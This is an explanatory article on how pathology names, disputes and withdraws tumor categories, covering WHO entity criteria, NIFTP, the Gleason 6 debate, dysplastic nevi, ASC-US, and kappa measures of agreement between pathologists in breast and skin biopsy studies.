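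The delay in naming these polyps mattered for patients' care because the diagnosis helps determine how soon a patient needs another colonoscopy. The World Health Organization (WHO) first included them in its tumor classification in 2010. Until then, according to *Serrated Colorectal Lesions*, doctors generally regarded serrated polyps as harmless and reported them as hyperplastic. Some patients with the riskier kind presumably went without the follow-up they needed.

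The class was still hard to diagnose after it was named. WHO's criteria originally required at least three distorted crypts, or two adjacent ones, while the American Gastroenterological Association accepted one. Such a difference can greatly change how common the lesion appears to be. In 2019, WHO decided that one unmistakably distorted crypt was enough. It also replaced "adenoma" with "lesion" because many of these growths have no dysplasia.

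In all four histories, pathologists coined the name before they knew the cause. But these four aren't a fair sample of new names, because all four categories survived. Pathologists have merged other proposed categories back into common ones, and including those would make early naming look less successful.

### How WHO admits a new entity

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the main body that adopts tumor categories. Its executive board started the classification project in 1956. *Objective and historical perspective*, from WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), traces the classification through six editions. The first edition was mostly a list of accepted terms with short descriptions. Today the volumes, known as the Blue Books, also cover genetics, outcome and epidemiology. The first volume of the sixth edition, on the digestive system, came out in print in July 2026.

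WHO calls a diagnostic category an entity. *The WHO Classification of Haematolymphoid Tumours* (Cree, 2022) describes how entities were chosen for the fifth edition of WHO's tumor classification. Pathology societies around the world nominate the standing members of an editorial board, who can serve at most six years. Experts join the board for each volume, chosen largely for their publications in the previous five years. The board meets to draft a list of entities, authors write up the evidence for each one, and the board meets again to weigh that evidence. The volume on blood and lymphoid tumors involved 420 authors and editors, and the public could comment on its draft list.

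Cree introduced this system as head of the program, partly because he objected to the previous arrangement, in which a self-appointed advisory committee had taken over production of the blood and lymphoid volume. He says the committee's process for choosing new members was obscure. This is one side of the dispute, but it shows that who sits on the committee can matter as much as the evidence.

According to Arends, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the 6th edition of the World Health Organization classification*, a new entity must differ from the main tumor type in at least two significant clinical, microscopic or molecular characteristics. Preferably, the difference also affects treatment or outcome. One form of gastrointestinal stromal tumor (GIST), in which the enzyme succinate dehydrogenase doesn't work, is now a separate entity. It differs from other GISTs clinically, microscopically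 and molecularly, and is often part of an inherited syndrome.

Boards sometimes reject proposals. *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026* (Quinn, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to reclassify adenomyoepithelioma, a breast tumor made of two cell types, based on its microscopic appearance. The proposal aimed to improve treatment decisions, but the board kept the old scheme because there was too little evidence about how patients fared.

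The most explicit rules come from brain tumor specialists who advise WHO. Hawkins, Aldape and colleagues (2025), in *cIMPACT‐NOW update 10*, recommend that a new type must have a clinical profile, covering prognosis or expected response to treatment, age, location and appearance on scans. It must also meet at least two of these three criteria:

- It forms its own cluster in large-scale molecular profiling, compared with a large reference set of known tumors.
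- It has characteristic genetic changes that drive the tumor.
- It has typical microscopic features.

At least two independent publications must also describe the type, preferably with more than ten patients each. A distinctive appearance under the microscope is therefore not enough, nor is it strictly required. The rules also exclude molecular clusters that only reflect where in the brain the tumors grew. Clusters of image patches need a similar safeguard against artifacts.

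Hawkins and colleagues applied the rules to 13 candidate types, and none qualified outright. Two counted as provisional, three were better described as variations or prognostic features of existing types, and eight fell short, many because they came from a single study or had little clinical information. The group also tested two established types, and both passed. This suggests the rules can separate well-studied tumors from recent proposals, although two is a small sample.

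Experts can still overlook evidence. Uttley, Indave and colleagues (2020), in *Invited commentary—WHO Classification of Tumours*, estimate that formally reviewing every topic in a single Blue Book could take 3,600 reviews, so the book's authors mostly rely on their own searches. They might miss studies or favor familiar ones, and a forceful colleague can dominate a meeting. Uttley and colleagues propose reserving systematic reviews for questions that affect classification or have major consequences for diagnosis. They recommend that reviewers publish their methods in advance, search at least two databases, have a second person check some of the work, and assess the studies for bias. Colling and colleagues (2023), in *New hierarchy of research evidence for tumour pathology*, have since used three rounds of surveys and a meeting to develop a ranking of evidence specifically for pathologists.

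After admitting an entity, the WHO also has to write criteria that laboratories with very different equipment can use. *The 5th edition of the World Health Organization Classification of Haematolymphoid Tumours* (Alaggio, Amador and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides criteria into two levels. Essential criteria are the minimum needed for a diagnosis, set so that as many laboratories as possible can make it. Desirable criteria help confirm or refine the diagnosis and usually need more advanced techniques.

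### What "provisional entity" has meant

The 2008 WHO classification of lymphoid tumors used "provisional entity" for promising patterns that needed more study. *The 2008 WHO classification of lymphoid neoplasms and beyond* (2011) explains that the working groups saw too little evidence at the time to recognize these as distinct diseases. Some later became full entities.

The 2022 edition of the World Health Organization classification of lymphoid tumors has no provisional entities. Alaggio and colleagues explain that such entities, by definition, lack sufficient evidence. *A comparison of the International Consensus and 5th World Health Organization classifications* reports that a rival system, the International Consensus Classification, kept them. The brain tumor group uses "provisional" for types that will likely gain full recognition but need more published cases first.

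Provisional names are useful because doctors can't easily collect cases of something that has no name, and without cases they can't learn whether it deserves one. In *When does a new sarcoma exist?*, Casali, Dei Tos and Gronchi (2020) argue that a new cluster of microscopic or molecular features should never be enough to establish a new type of sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue, and that researchers should try to show that the disease runs a distinct course. But they accept a provisional label for rare tumors that resemble a normal tissue or have a clear-cut new form, because the label helps in collecting clinical data.

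Dropping the provisional label doesn't remove this need. The sixth edition's digestive volume includes amphicrine-like carcinomas, in which cells resembling hormone-producing cells mix closely with other cancer cells, or single cells have features of both. One type, found in the appendix, has its own prognosis, but it is unknown whether these tumors behave distinctively in most other organs. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that including them may be controversial and hope that the new category will help researchers collect the missing data. A provisional label would have made that uncertainty visible in the name.

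### Fleck on learning to see

Pathologists had looked at sessile serrated lesions for years and reported them as hyperplastic polyps. Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist, developed a theory in the 1930s that helps explain how experts can overlook something in plain view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he held that people immediately see whole forms, such as a house or a lady with a dog, rather than building them up from points and lines. He thought people learn these forms from others, or in his words, "we see with the eyes of the collective body".

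Ludwik Fleck called a group of people who exchange ideas a thought collective, and their shared readiness to perceive and think in certain ways a thought style. A layperson who watches a laboratory experiment will describe many accidental details and miss what matters. An expert has studied many examples of a disease and of other diseases, and has learned what the disease is supposed to be and how it develops. After enough training, the expert recognizes it directly, as a reader recognizes the letter A in many shapes without being able to explain how.

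When the phenomenon is new, though, experts are in the same position as laypeople. Fleck thought that researchers first compare it with forms they know, while noting where the comparison fails. As they exchange descriptions, they gradually change the old forms, until the group is ready to see a new one. They then drop the comparisons from their papers and simply report what they observed. Students then learn the new form from textbooks and come to see it as if it had always been obvious.

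The serrated lesion fits this account well. Early reports described it by its resemblance to hyperplastic polyps, and pathologists now learn it as a separate class. The term "stromal tumor" was also first used for tumors that fell between two known kinds. The koilocyte fits less well, because two people described and named it from what they saw, though even their name compares the cell to something hollow.

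Fleck also made the more radical claim that scientific facts are social constructs. Readers can accept the histories without accepting this claim. HPV16 DNA was in cervical cancers whether or not pathologists had learned to recognize koilocytes. Fleck himself allowed that a community can't choose its results once it has settled on its concepts and methods. He based his account of perception on examples from the history of medicine, not on experiments with observers, so it is best treated as a plausible explanation that researchers can test.

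If Fleck was right, showing experts an unfamiliar pattern once is a poor test of whether the pattern is real. Suppose several pathologists look at ten patches for an unnamed feature and disagree or see nothing in common. Fleck would predict this for any new form, so it doesn't show that the feature is meaningless or invisible to people. Quick agreement can mislead too, because experts tend to reach first for the nearest form they know, as when pathologists readily agreed for years on the label "hyperplastic polyp."

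A better test would resemble pathology training. The pathologists would study many examples of the feature from different patients, along with similar-looking patches that lack it, and discuss what they see. They would then try to identify the feature in new cases. If they failed after this training, that would be much stronger evidence that people can't recognize the feature. Success would show that people can learn to recognize it, but the feature could still be an artifact.

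## How pathology disputes, renames and withdraws categories

Pathologists keep arguing about a category after naming it. Some disputes end once someone has followed enough patients, but others continue for decades, usually because the two sides disagree about what the name is for.

### The thyroid tumor renamed NIFTP

Papillary thyroid carcinoma is named for its papillae, or finger-like growths, but pathologists diagnose it by the look of the nuclei. In the mid-1970s they began to recognize a follicular variant, which has the same nuclei but grows as small round follicles. Some of these tumors sit inside a capsule and have not invaded anything, so the nuclei are the only evidence of cancer, and experts often disagree about them.

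Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016), in *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, put the encapsulated form at 10% to 20% of all thyroid cancers diagnosed in Europe and North America. Most of these patients were treated as if they had ordinary papillary cancer, which could mean losing the whole thyroid and then taking radioactive iodine. There were already signs that this treatment was too much. *Noninvasive Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* describes a study of 42 noninvasive tumors that Liu and colleagues published in 2006. Surgeons had removed only one lobe of the thyroid in 31 cases, and after a median of 11 years no tumor had come back or reached the lymph nodes.

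Nikiforov's working group included 24 thyroid pathologists from seven countries, two endocrinologists, a surgeon, a psychiatrist and a thyroid cancer survivor who served as a patient advocate. Thirteen institutions contributed 268 tumors, 138 of them supposedly noninvasive. Each pathologist independently diagnosed the scanned slides without knowing the patients' outcomes. At least half of the pathologists gave the expected diagnosis for 105 of the 138.

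The group then held eight weeks of teleconferences to agree on criteria, and reviewed again the 30 noninvasive cases they had disagreed about most. They excluded 28 cases, half of them because the nuclei were not abnormal enough, and removed one duplicate. They did not see the outcomes until a meeting in Boston in March 2015.

| | Noninvasive | Invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 109 | 101 |
| Median follow-up | 13 years | 3.5 years |
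| Only one lobe removed | 67 | 15 |
| Radioactive iodine given | 0 | 85 |
| Recurrence, spread or other adverse event | 0 | 12 |
| Deaths from the disease | 0 | 2 |

The patients with invasive tumors had more treatment and a shorter follow-up, and still did worse. That makes the contrast hard to explain away.

Zero events in 109 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The noninvasive group also included only patients with at least ten years of follow-up and no radioactive iodine treatment. That rule may have excluded some bad outcomes, because someone who died of the tumor in the fourth year could not have met it, and a doctor worried about a recurrence might have given iodine. Earlier reports offer some reassurance. Nikiforov and colleagues counted two recurrences among 352 well-documented cases, and in one of the two the surgeon had not removed the whole tumor.

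The group dropped "carcinoma" and chose "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. They kept "neoplasm" because 78% of the genetically tested tumors that stayed in the category carried mutations of the kind that drive true tumor growth. They also wanted words that kept their meaning in other languages. They estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year.

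To make the diagnosis repeatable, they introduced a score based on the nuclei. It gives one point each for abnormal size and shape, irregular outlines, and cleared-out chromatin (the material that holds the DNA). A diagnosis of NIFTP requires two or three points. On 26 new cases, with genetic tests as the reference, the score identified 98.6% of NIFTPs and ruled out NIFTP in 90.1% of benign nodules.

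The first criteria allowed papillae in up to 1% of the tumor, but a tumor with a few papillae might be a classic papillary carcinoma, which can spread. cancer.fr's *Change in diagnostic criteria for noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm* summarizes a review of five studies, with 587 patients in all, that examined the risk of confusing the two tumor types. In 2018, stricter criteria ruled out any well-formed papillae, so fewer tumors qualified for the name, which stayed the same.

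NIFTP is less common than its inventors predicted. *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* cites a meta-analysis that puts it at 9.1% of papillary thyroid carcinomas. Pathologists in Asia diagnose it less often than those in the West, which the paper attributes more to how they judge the slides than to ethnic differences. The paper also notes that nobody can diagnose NIFTP before surgery, because a needle sample can't show whether the capsule is intact. Patients therefore still need the first operation, though the new name can spare them further treatment.

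### Whether the lowest prostate grade is cancer

Grade Group 1 covers prostate tumors made up entirely of Gleason pattern 3. Proposals to stop calling them cancer go back more than a decade. In *Gleason 6 prostate cancer*, Burke (2022) quotes one by Laura Esserman and colleagues, who suggested the name "indolent lesions of epithelial origin", or IDLE.

The urologist Scott Eggener has argued for renaming by citing two series of men whose prostates were removed, according to UroToday's *Public Health Would Dramatically Improve if Gleason 6 (Grade Group 1)* (2024). In one series of 14,000, no Gleason 6 tumor had spread to the lymph nodes. In the other, of 12,000, the risk of dying from prostate cancer within 15 years of surgery was 0%. Cooperberg, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *When is prostate cancer really cancer?*, add that autopsies find these tumors so often in older men that they may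 be a normal part of aging. Guidelines recommend active surveillance, which means regular tests and treatment only if something changes. But up to 40% of American men with the diagnosis still have treatment, according to UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?*. Surgery and radiation can damage urinary, bowel and sexual function, and men can lose their life insurance just because the diagnosis is called "cancer".

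The main objection to renaming is that these tumors invade the tissue around them, and invasion is what makes a tumor a carcinoma. Iczkowski, Molina and colleagues, in *Low-grade prostate cancer should still be labelled cancer*, add that the cells look much like those of higher grades and that the genetic changes overlap. They reject the comparison with NIFTP because it is noninvasive by definition and pathologists confirm it after a surgeon has removed the whole tumor, whereas a prostate biopsy takes only a few needle cores. UroToday (2024) reports that Martin Gleave made the same point when he argued against renaming at the symposium where Eggener spoke.

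Pattern 3 glands often grow next to pattern 4, so Iczkowski and colleagues also ask whether pattern 3, if it is not cancer by itself, becomes cancer when pattern 4 appears beside it. They cite a trial in which 20 of 261 men with this grade (7.7%) died of prostate cancer after being assigned to watchful waiting.

The trial's death rate of 7.7% is compatible with Eggener's rate of zero because they cover different groups of men. Eggener counted men whose whole prostate a pathologist could examine. The men in the trial still had their prostates, and the needle had probably missed higher-grade tumor in some of them. That risk remains today. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Not All Low-Grade Prostate Cancers Are Low Risk* describes a 2025 study in which one in six men with a Grade Group 1 biopsy had intermediate- or high-risk disease when researchers also considered other clinical findings.

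The two sides disagree more about what a biopsy can establish than about the tumor itself. In CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a ‘noncancer’ nomenclature change* (2025), the pathologist Ming Zhou argues for the change and Rajal Shah argues against it. Both accept that Grade Group 1 is cancer under the microscope. Both would also drop the cancer label when a pathologist has examined the entire prostate and found nothing worse, but that examination is possible only after the operation that renaming is meant to prevent.

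For biopsies, Zhou would write "prostatic neoplasm" and add a comment that its behavior is uncertain. Shah expects some patients to skip follow-up, and expects pathologists to move borderline cases up to Grade Group 2 for fear of missing a dangerous cancer. In a survey by the Genitourinary Pathology Society, 74% of pathologists shared this worry about overgrading, and 82% of the 196 respondents opposed the change. Iczkowski and colleagues report that 89% of 314 respondents in the International Society of Urological Pathology also wanted to keep the word "cancer". The joint *Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology white paper* (Shah, Paner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can reliably recognize a harmless prostate cancer on a needle biopsy.

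In 2026 the advocates shifted to the word "precancerous". Andrew Vickers, Eggener and others modeled what would happen if American doctors adopted it. UCLA Health reports that they estimated the change would prevent 2,835 prostate cancer deaths a year because more men would agree to screening, but cause 452 because some would drop out of surveillance. The net benefit depends on the model's assumptions about how men would respond to the word. Wolinsky, who campaigns for renaming, reports in *'Threading the Clinical Needle' on Gleason 6/GG1* that the new wording persuaded Peter Carroll, a pioneer of active surveillance who had long resisted the idea.

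In *Impact of diagnostic labels*, Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) tested how much the word matters. They asked 1,340 Australian men, and 1,435 women with male partners, to imagine the diagnosis, and varied the label and how much participants learned about the benefits and harms of each option. Replacing "cancer" with "neoplasm" lowered men's preference for surgery or radiation by about four or five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining "neoplasm" with fuller information lowered that preference by nine points among men and 13 among women, differences unlikely to be due to chance.

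Treatment of low-risk prostate cancer has changed even though the disease has not been renamed. Leigh (2026), in *For Early Prostate Cancer ‘Active Surveillance’ Is Now #1 Choice*, reports that 93% of US veterans with low-risk prostate cancer were on active surveillance in 2024, up from 27% in 2005. Veterans have their own health system, so other patients may lag behind, but the figure shows that doctors can greatly reduce overtreatment while still saying "cancer". For now, Grade Group 1 is still called cancer, and the review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (October 2026) treats the terminology as an open debate.

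### Whether the dysplastic nevus is a separate thing

In 1978 Clark and colleagues described families whose members had many odd-looking moles and a raised risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They first called the condition "B-K mole syndrome", and the moles later became known as dysplastic nevi (a nevus is a mole). Doctors then found similar moles in people with no such family history. According to *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions*, the concept, its relevance and its definition have been in dispute ever since.

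Those who consider the moles a separate entity argue that they have a recognizable appearance and are associated with melanoma. Clark described five microscopic features, including abnormal nuclei in the pigment cells and layers of fibrous tissue beneath them. People whose moles have more abnormal cells also have a higher risk of melanoma.

That last finding supports the other side equally well. If risk rises with the degree of abnormality, the moles may lie on a continuum from ordinary to very abnormal, and a pathologist who calls one dysplastic is choosing a point on it. *Eleven Primary Melanomas, Colon Cancer, and Atypical Nevi in the Same Patient* reports that many pathologists grade the moles as mild, moderate or severe, but that they have little consensus on what the grades mean and agree poorly in studies. Estimates of how many people have such a mole run from 2% to 53%, depending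 on whether a doctor examines the skin or a pathologist examines the tissue, so the studies are very unlikely to be counting the same thing.

Disagreement over the definition also makes the evidence harder to combine. *The Association of Nevus-Associated Melanoma with Common or Dysplastic Melanocytic Nevus* lists the criteria used in the studies it pooled. Clark's study used the five features, two others used the dermatopathologist Ackerman's criteria, and one reported no criteria.

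Dividing a continuum into categories can still be useful. Gleason patterns 3 and 4 shade into each other too, and pathologists keep the distinction because it predicts outcome. The case for the dysplastic nevus as a category is weaker because pathologists disagree about where to draw the line. The evidence fits a graded marker of risk better than a distinct disease.

The word "dysplastic" is also a problem because it suggests a step on the way to cancer. Melanoma can arise in one of these moles, but the risk seems very low, and pathologists don't regard them as true precursors. In 1990 IARC recommended "atypical nevi" instead, but the old term is still widely used, and WHO's 2018 classification of skin tumors kept it.

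### Two lists of lymphomas

The lymphoma dispute began as a disagreement over who should decide the classification. Cree had replaced the old advisory committee for the blood and lymphoid volume. According to *Precision hematology*, the executive committees of the Society for Hematopathology and the European Association for Haematopathology complained that the societies had no oversight of the fifth edition and that WHO had not followed a formal advisory process. They endorsed a separate committee, which made its own update of WHO's 2017 list. Pathologists therefore got two lists in 2022, WHO's fifth edition and the International Consensus Classification (ICC).

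The committees had much the same evidence and used similar methods. Ferry, Hill and Hsi (2024), in *Mature B, T and NK-cell, plasma cell and histiocytic/dendritic cell neoplasms*, note that both drew on pathologists and clinicians and worked from data and by consensus. *A Comparison of the Fifth World Health Organization and the International Consensus* adds that both lists sort lymphomas first by the normal cell they resemble and then by that cell's maturity.

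Evidence doesn't determine how different a group of tumors must be to count as a separate category. The ICC kept provisional entities and WHO didn't, so a promising group with incomplete evidence can have its own entry in the ICC's list but fall under a broader category in WHO's. For example, neither committee has the facts wrong about aggressive B-cell lymphomas with rearrangements in the genes *MYC* and *BCL6*, but the ICC lists them as a provisional entity and WHO divides them among broader types.

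A patient's diagnosis can now depend on which classification the laboratory uses. *Comparison of the World Health Organisation and International Consensus Classification* (Cassim, Nell and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as similar but conflicting, and reports that hematologists debate which one suits clinical use.

Much of the work since then has gone into translating between the two lists. Experts working under the board of the European Hematology Association wrote two documents, one for lymphoid and one for myeloid tumors, on how each list differs from the 2017 one. Several reviews, including *A comparison of the International Consensus and 5th World Health Organization classifications*, compare the definitions. These guides help a doctor convert one diagnosis into the other, but both lists remain in use. More data may bring the lists closer together. *A Diagnostic Approach in Large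 B-Cell Lymphomas* points out that both committees promoted some of the same provisional entities to full status, so they do converge when the evidence is good enough.

### A category for not being sure

Some cervical smears look neither normal nor clearly abnormal. In 1988 the Bethesda System, an American scheme for reporting smears, gave them a category, atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance (now shortened to ASC-US). Squamous cells are the flat cells that cover the outer part of the cervix. The category lets a pathologist report that something looks wrong without diagnosing a precancerous lesion or calling the smear normal.

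The diagnosis "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance" was not much help at first. *Prevalence of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grades II/III and cervical cancer* reports that the initial advice was to send women with this diagnosis for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and that a large proportion turned out to have no precancerous lesion. *Atypical Squamous Cells of Undetermined Significance* reports that more than two million American women a year received the diagnosis, and that its frequency ranged from 1.6% to 9% across laboratories.

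A test for high-risk types of HPV made the ASC-US category useful. ALTS, a large American trial, enrolled 3,488 women with ASC-US. *High-risk human papillomavirus genotyping in women with atypical squamous cells* reports that 50.6% of the women tested positive and 11.4% of all the women had CIN2+, meaning a moderate or worse precancerous change or cancer. The test detected 95.9% of the CIN2+ cases. At these rates, about 494 of every 1,000 women with ASC-US test negative and can avoid colposcopy, but about five of them have CIN2+ that the test missed.

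The same test was of little use for women with a low-grade lesion, which is a more definite finding than ASC-US. About 85% of them tested positive, according to *Human papillomavirus viral load in predicting high-grade CIN*, so most would still have gone to colposcopy. ASC-US was a useful category because an independent measurement could divide the women in it into two groups with very different risks.

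The women in ALTS were younger and more exposed to HPV than the general population, so its figures may not apply everywhere. A study at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California found a similar share testing positive for HPV (48.4%), though only 7.7% had CIN2+.

A pathologist who fears missing a cancer can put almost any doubtful smear into such a category. *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology* calls the diagnosis undesirable but inevitable, and argues that laboratories should keep it to a minimum because pathologists apply it inconsistently and it can lead to needless treatment. Laboratories can detect overuse by comparing the number of uncertain reports with the number of definite lesions, or by tracking the share of women with ASC-US who test positive for HPV. That share falls if pathologists start to put normal smears in the category. *Use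 of the ThinPrep® Imaging System does not alter the frequency* describes a laboratory that used this share to control its ASC-US rate while introducing a new imaging system. The laboratory aimed for the 50% positive share seen in ALTS, but the paper argues that any stable level would work.

### How a name does harm

Doctors choose treatment by diagnosis, so a tumor called carcinoma gets treated as one. The name itself can also mislead. Mycosis fungoides is a lymphoma of the skin, but its name suggests a fungal infection, and *Misnomers in Dermatology and Other Medical Specialties* describes a patient whose doctors had prescribed an antifungal drug for it. The paper also discusses "sporadic cretinism", which doctors confused with a condition in which the mental impairment begins in the womb. This may have delayed treatment that would have prevented intellectual disability in some children.

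Names also affect what researchers count. Pathologists increasingly called certain thyroid tumors follicular-variant carcinomas instead of follicular adenomas, which are benign. *Review of Factors Related to the Thyroid Cancer Epidemic* suggests that this explains part of the rise in thyroid cancer. If so, anyone looking for an environmental cause would have been trying to explain an increase that came partly from relabeling.

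Correcting a name is slow even when the evidence is good. Ten years passed between Liu's series and the renaming of the tumor as NIFTP, and the attempt to retire "dysplastic nevus" has had little success in more than thirty years. Renaming also leaves old records under the old name, so a researcher who wants to study NIFTP in tissue from the 1990s has to search under "carcinoma" and look at the slides again. Nikiforov's panel excluded a fifth of the supposedly noninvasive cases it found that way.

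The argument for provisional names, despite these problems, is that doctors can't easily collect examples of something that has no name. Thirteen institutions could find 268 thyroid tumors, some with more than twenty years of follow-up, because pathologists had filed them under a shared diagnosis. That diagnosis had led to overtreatment, but it also allowed researchers to gather the evidence against it. Similarly, ALTS could enroll its 3,488 women because laboratories were already reporting ASC-US.

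Researchers need a stable term and criteria that others can apply in order to collect cases, but the term doesn't have to imply danger. A plain description of an encapsulated thyroid tumor with unusual nuclei would have worked as well as "carcinoma" for archiving cases. Neutral wording isn't enough to prevent harm, though. The early ASC-US patients went to colposcopy because nobody had a better plan for them. A working label for a feature that a model has found could cause the same harm if it appears in a patient's report before anyone knows what a doctor should do about it.

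## Measuring whether pathologists agree

A working label is useful only if different people apply it to the same cases. Pathologists have tested their terms this way for decades, by giving several people the same slides and comparing their diagnoses. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two readers choose the same label. But two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so many studies report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

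### How kappa works

Suppose two pathologists, A and B, each read 100 slides and decide whether a pattern is present.

| | B: present | B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| A: present | 20 | 10 |
| A: absent | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 slides, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each reports the pattern on 30 slides. If each had chosen those slides at random, both would say "present" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of slides and "absent" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

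κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, and these two pathologists achieved about half of it. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Suppose instead that the pattern is rare. Both pathologists report it on two slides, each reports it on three more that the other calls negative, and both call the remaining 92 negative. Raw agreement rises to 0.94. But each pathologist now answers "absent" 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

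The lower kappa partly reflects weaker agreement about where the rare pattern is present. At least one of the two pathologists reported it on eight slides, but both reported it on only two of those. In the first example, both reported the pattern on 20 of the 40 slides where at least one did. Most of the 94% agreement comes from slides where neither pathologist reported the rare pattern.

Kappa also falls when a finding is rarer, even if the readers are equally skilled. For example, two readers might each find a pattern on 90% of the slides that contain it and wrongly report it on 5% of the others, with independent mistakes. Their kappa would be about 0.72 if half the slides contained the pattern, but about 0.41 if one in twenty did. Comparing kappas from two studies can therefore mislead unless the finding was about equally common in both.

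*Towards a New Standard* tested a microscope that images breast tissue during cancer surgery, and two pathologists made 146 paired assessments. They agreed 97.3% of the time on whether tumor was present, with a kappa of 0.94. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment, but with a kappa of only 0.65, presumably because nearly all the specimens were suitable.

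Some researchers use a coefficient that depends less on how common the finding is, such as the Brennan-Prediger coefficient. *Qualitative and Quantitative Inter-Observer Agreement of Multiparametric Whole-Body MRI*, a study of scans from myeloma patients, reports it alongside a kappa of 0.23 for a site with only two positive cases. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient assumes that readers guess each label equally often, so with two labels chance agreement is always 0.5. The rare example above would score 0.88, but two readers who each picked five slides out of 100 at random would still score about 0.81. Publishing the full table of counts alongside any coefficient is safer.

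Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers. For each case, it counts the pairs of readers who agree. Eight readers form 28 pairs, so if six say "mole" and two say "melanoma", 15 pairs agree on mole and one agrees on melanoma, for 16 out of 28, or 0.57. The average over all cases is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of the labels' overall shares, and the formula for kappa is the same as before. Under a widely used convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the convention doesn't adjust for how common the finding was.

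### Borderline breast lesions

Cells can overgrow inside the milk ducts of the breast without invading the surrounding tissue. Pathologists divide these growths into usual hyperplasia, a harmless-looking excess of cells; atypical hyperplasia, which has some features of cancer; and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancer still confined to the duct.

In 1991 Juan Rosai published a test of these categories. He sent 17 borderline lesions to five breast specialists, who used whatever criteria they normally applied. No lesion received the same diagnosis from all five specialists, and only three received the same diagnosis from four of them.

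Schnitt and colleagues ran a similar test in 1992 with six specialists and 24 lesions, but this time the readers first received written criteria and teaching slides. All six agreed on 58% of the lesions, and at least four agreed on 92%. *Intraductal Proliferative Lesions of the Breast* (Rosai, 2015) lists both panels, and Fechner, Kempson and Page served on both. Better readers are therefore unlikely to be the only reason agreement improved.

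The difference between the two studies' results may still be partly due to their use of different lesions. Later results were also less encouraging. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) cites a European study in which 23 pathologists used predefined criteria and reached a kappa of only 0.35 for atypical ductal hyperplasia. It also cites a review in which kappas for the same diagnosis ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, with higher values among experienced readers and those who had taken a tutorial.

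Pathologists who aren't specialists read most biopsies. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues recruited 115 practicing pathologists from eight US states. Only six of the pathologists had completed a fellowship in breast pathology. Each read 60 biopsies from a collection of 240, with one glass slide per case. The researchers told them the woman's age and the type of biopsy but gave them no diagnostic definitions. Three leading breast pathologists had already read all 240 cases separately, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

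The 115 pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings, but the rate varied greatly by category.

| Reference diagnosis | Matched | Less serious diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Panel members' own first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

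On one atypia slide, nine pathologists diagnosed a benign lesion, 13 diagnosed atypia and five diagnosed DCIS. The panel did better, but the last column compares its members with a reference they had helped to set. Before they met, all three gave the same diagnosis in 75% of cases.

Atypia made up 30% of the test cases, compared with 4% to 10% in ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues wanted enough difficult cases to measure agreement precisely. The 75.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often breast biopsies in general get the panel's diagnosis. The pathologists had some sense of when their readings were uncertain. They matched the panel's diagnosis in 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder.

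### Reading the same skin biopsy twice

Two pathologists may disagree because they have different standards, or because neither is consistent. Having pathologists read the same biopsies twice helps to separate these explanations. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) used repeat readings in a study of moles and melanomas with 187 pathologists and 240 biopsies.

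The pathologists used ten different diagnostic terms per case on average, and for one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 terms. Many of these terms would lead to the same treatment, so Elmore and colleagues sorted them into five classes, from class I (no further treatment) to class V (wide surgery and perhaps more). The percentages below therefore don't count different terms within the same class as disagreement.

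At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again, without knowing that they were the same cases.

| Class and example | Same pathologist, second reading | Two different pathologists | Match with expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: common mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately dysplastic nevus | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
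| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

The first two columns of percentages group cases by their class from the first reading, and the last column groups them by the panel's diagnosis. Across all classes, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 67% of the time (κ = 0.57), and two different pathologists agreed 55% of the time (κ = 0.42).

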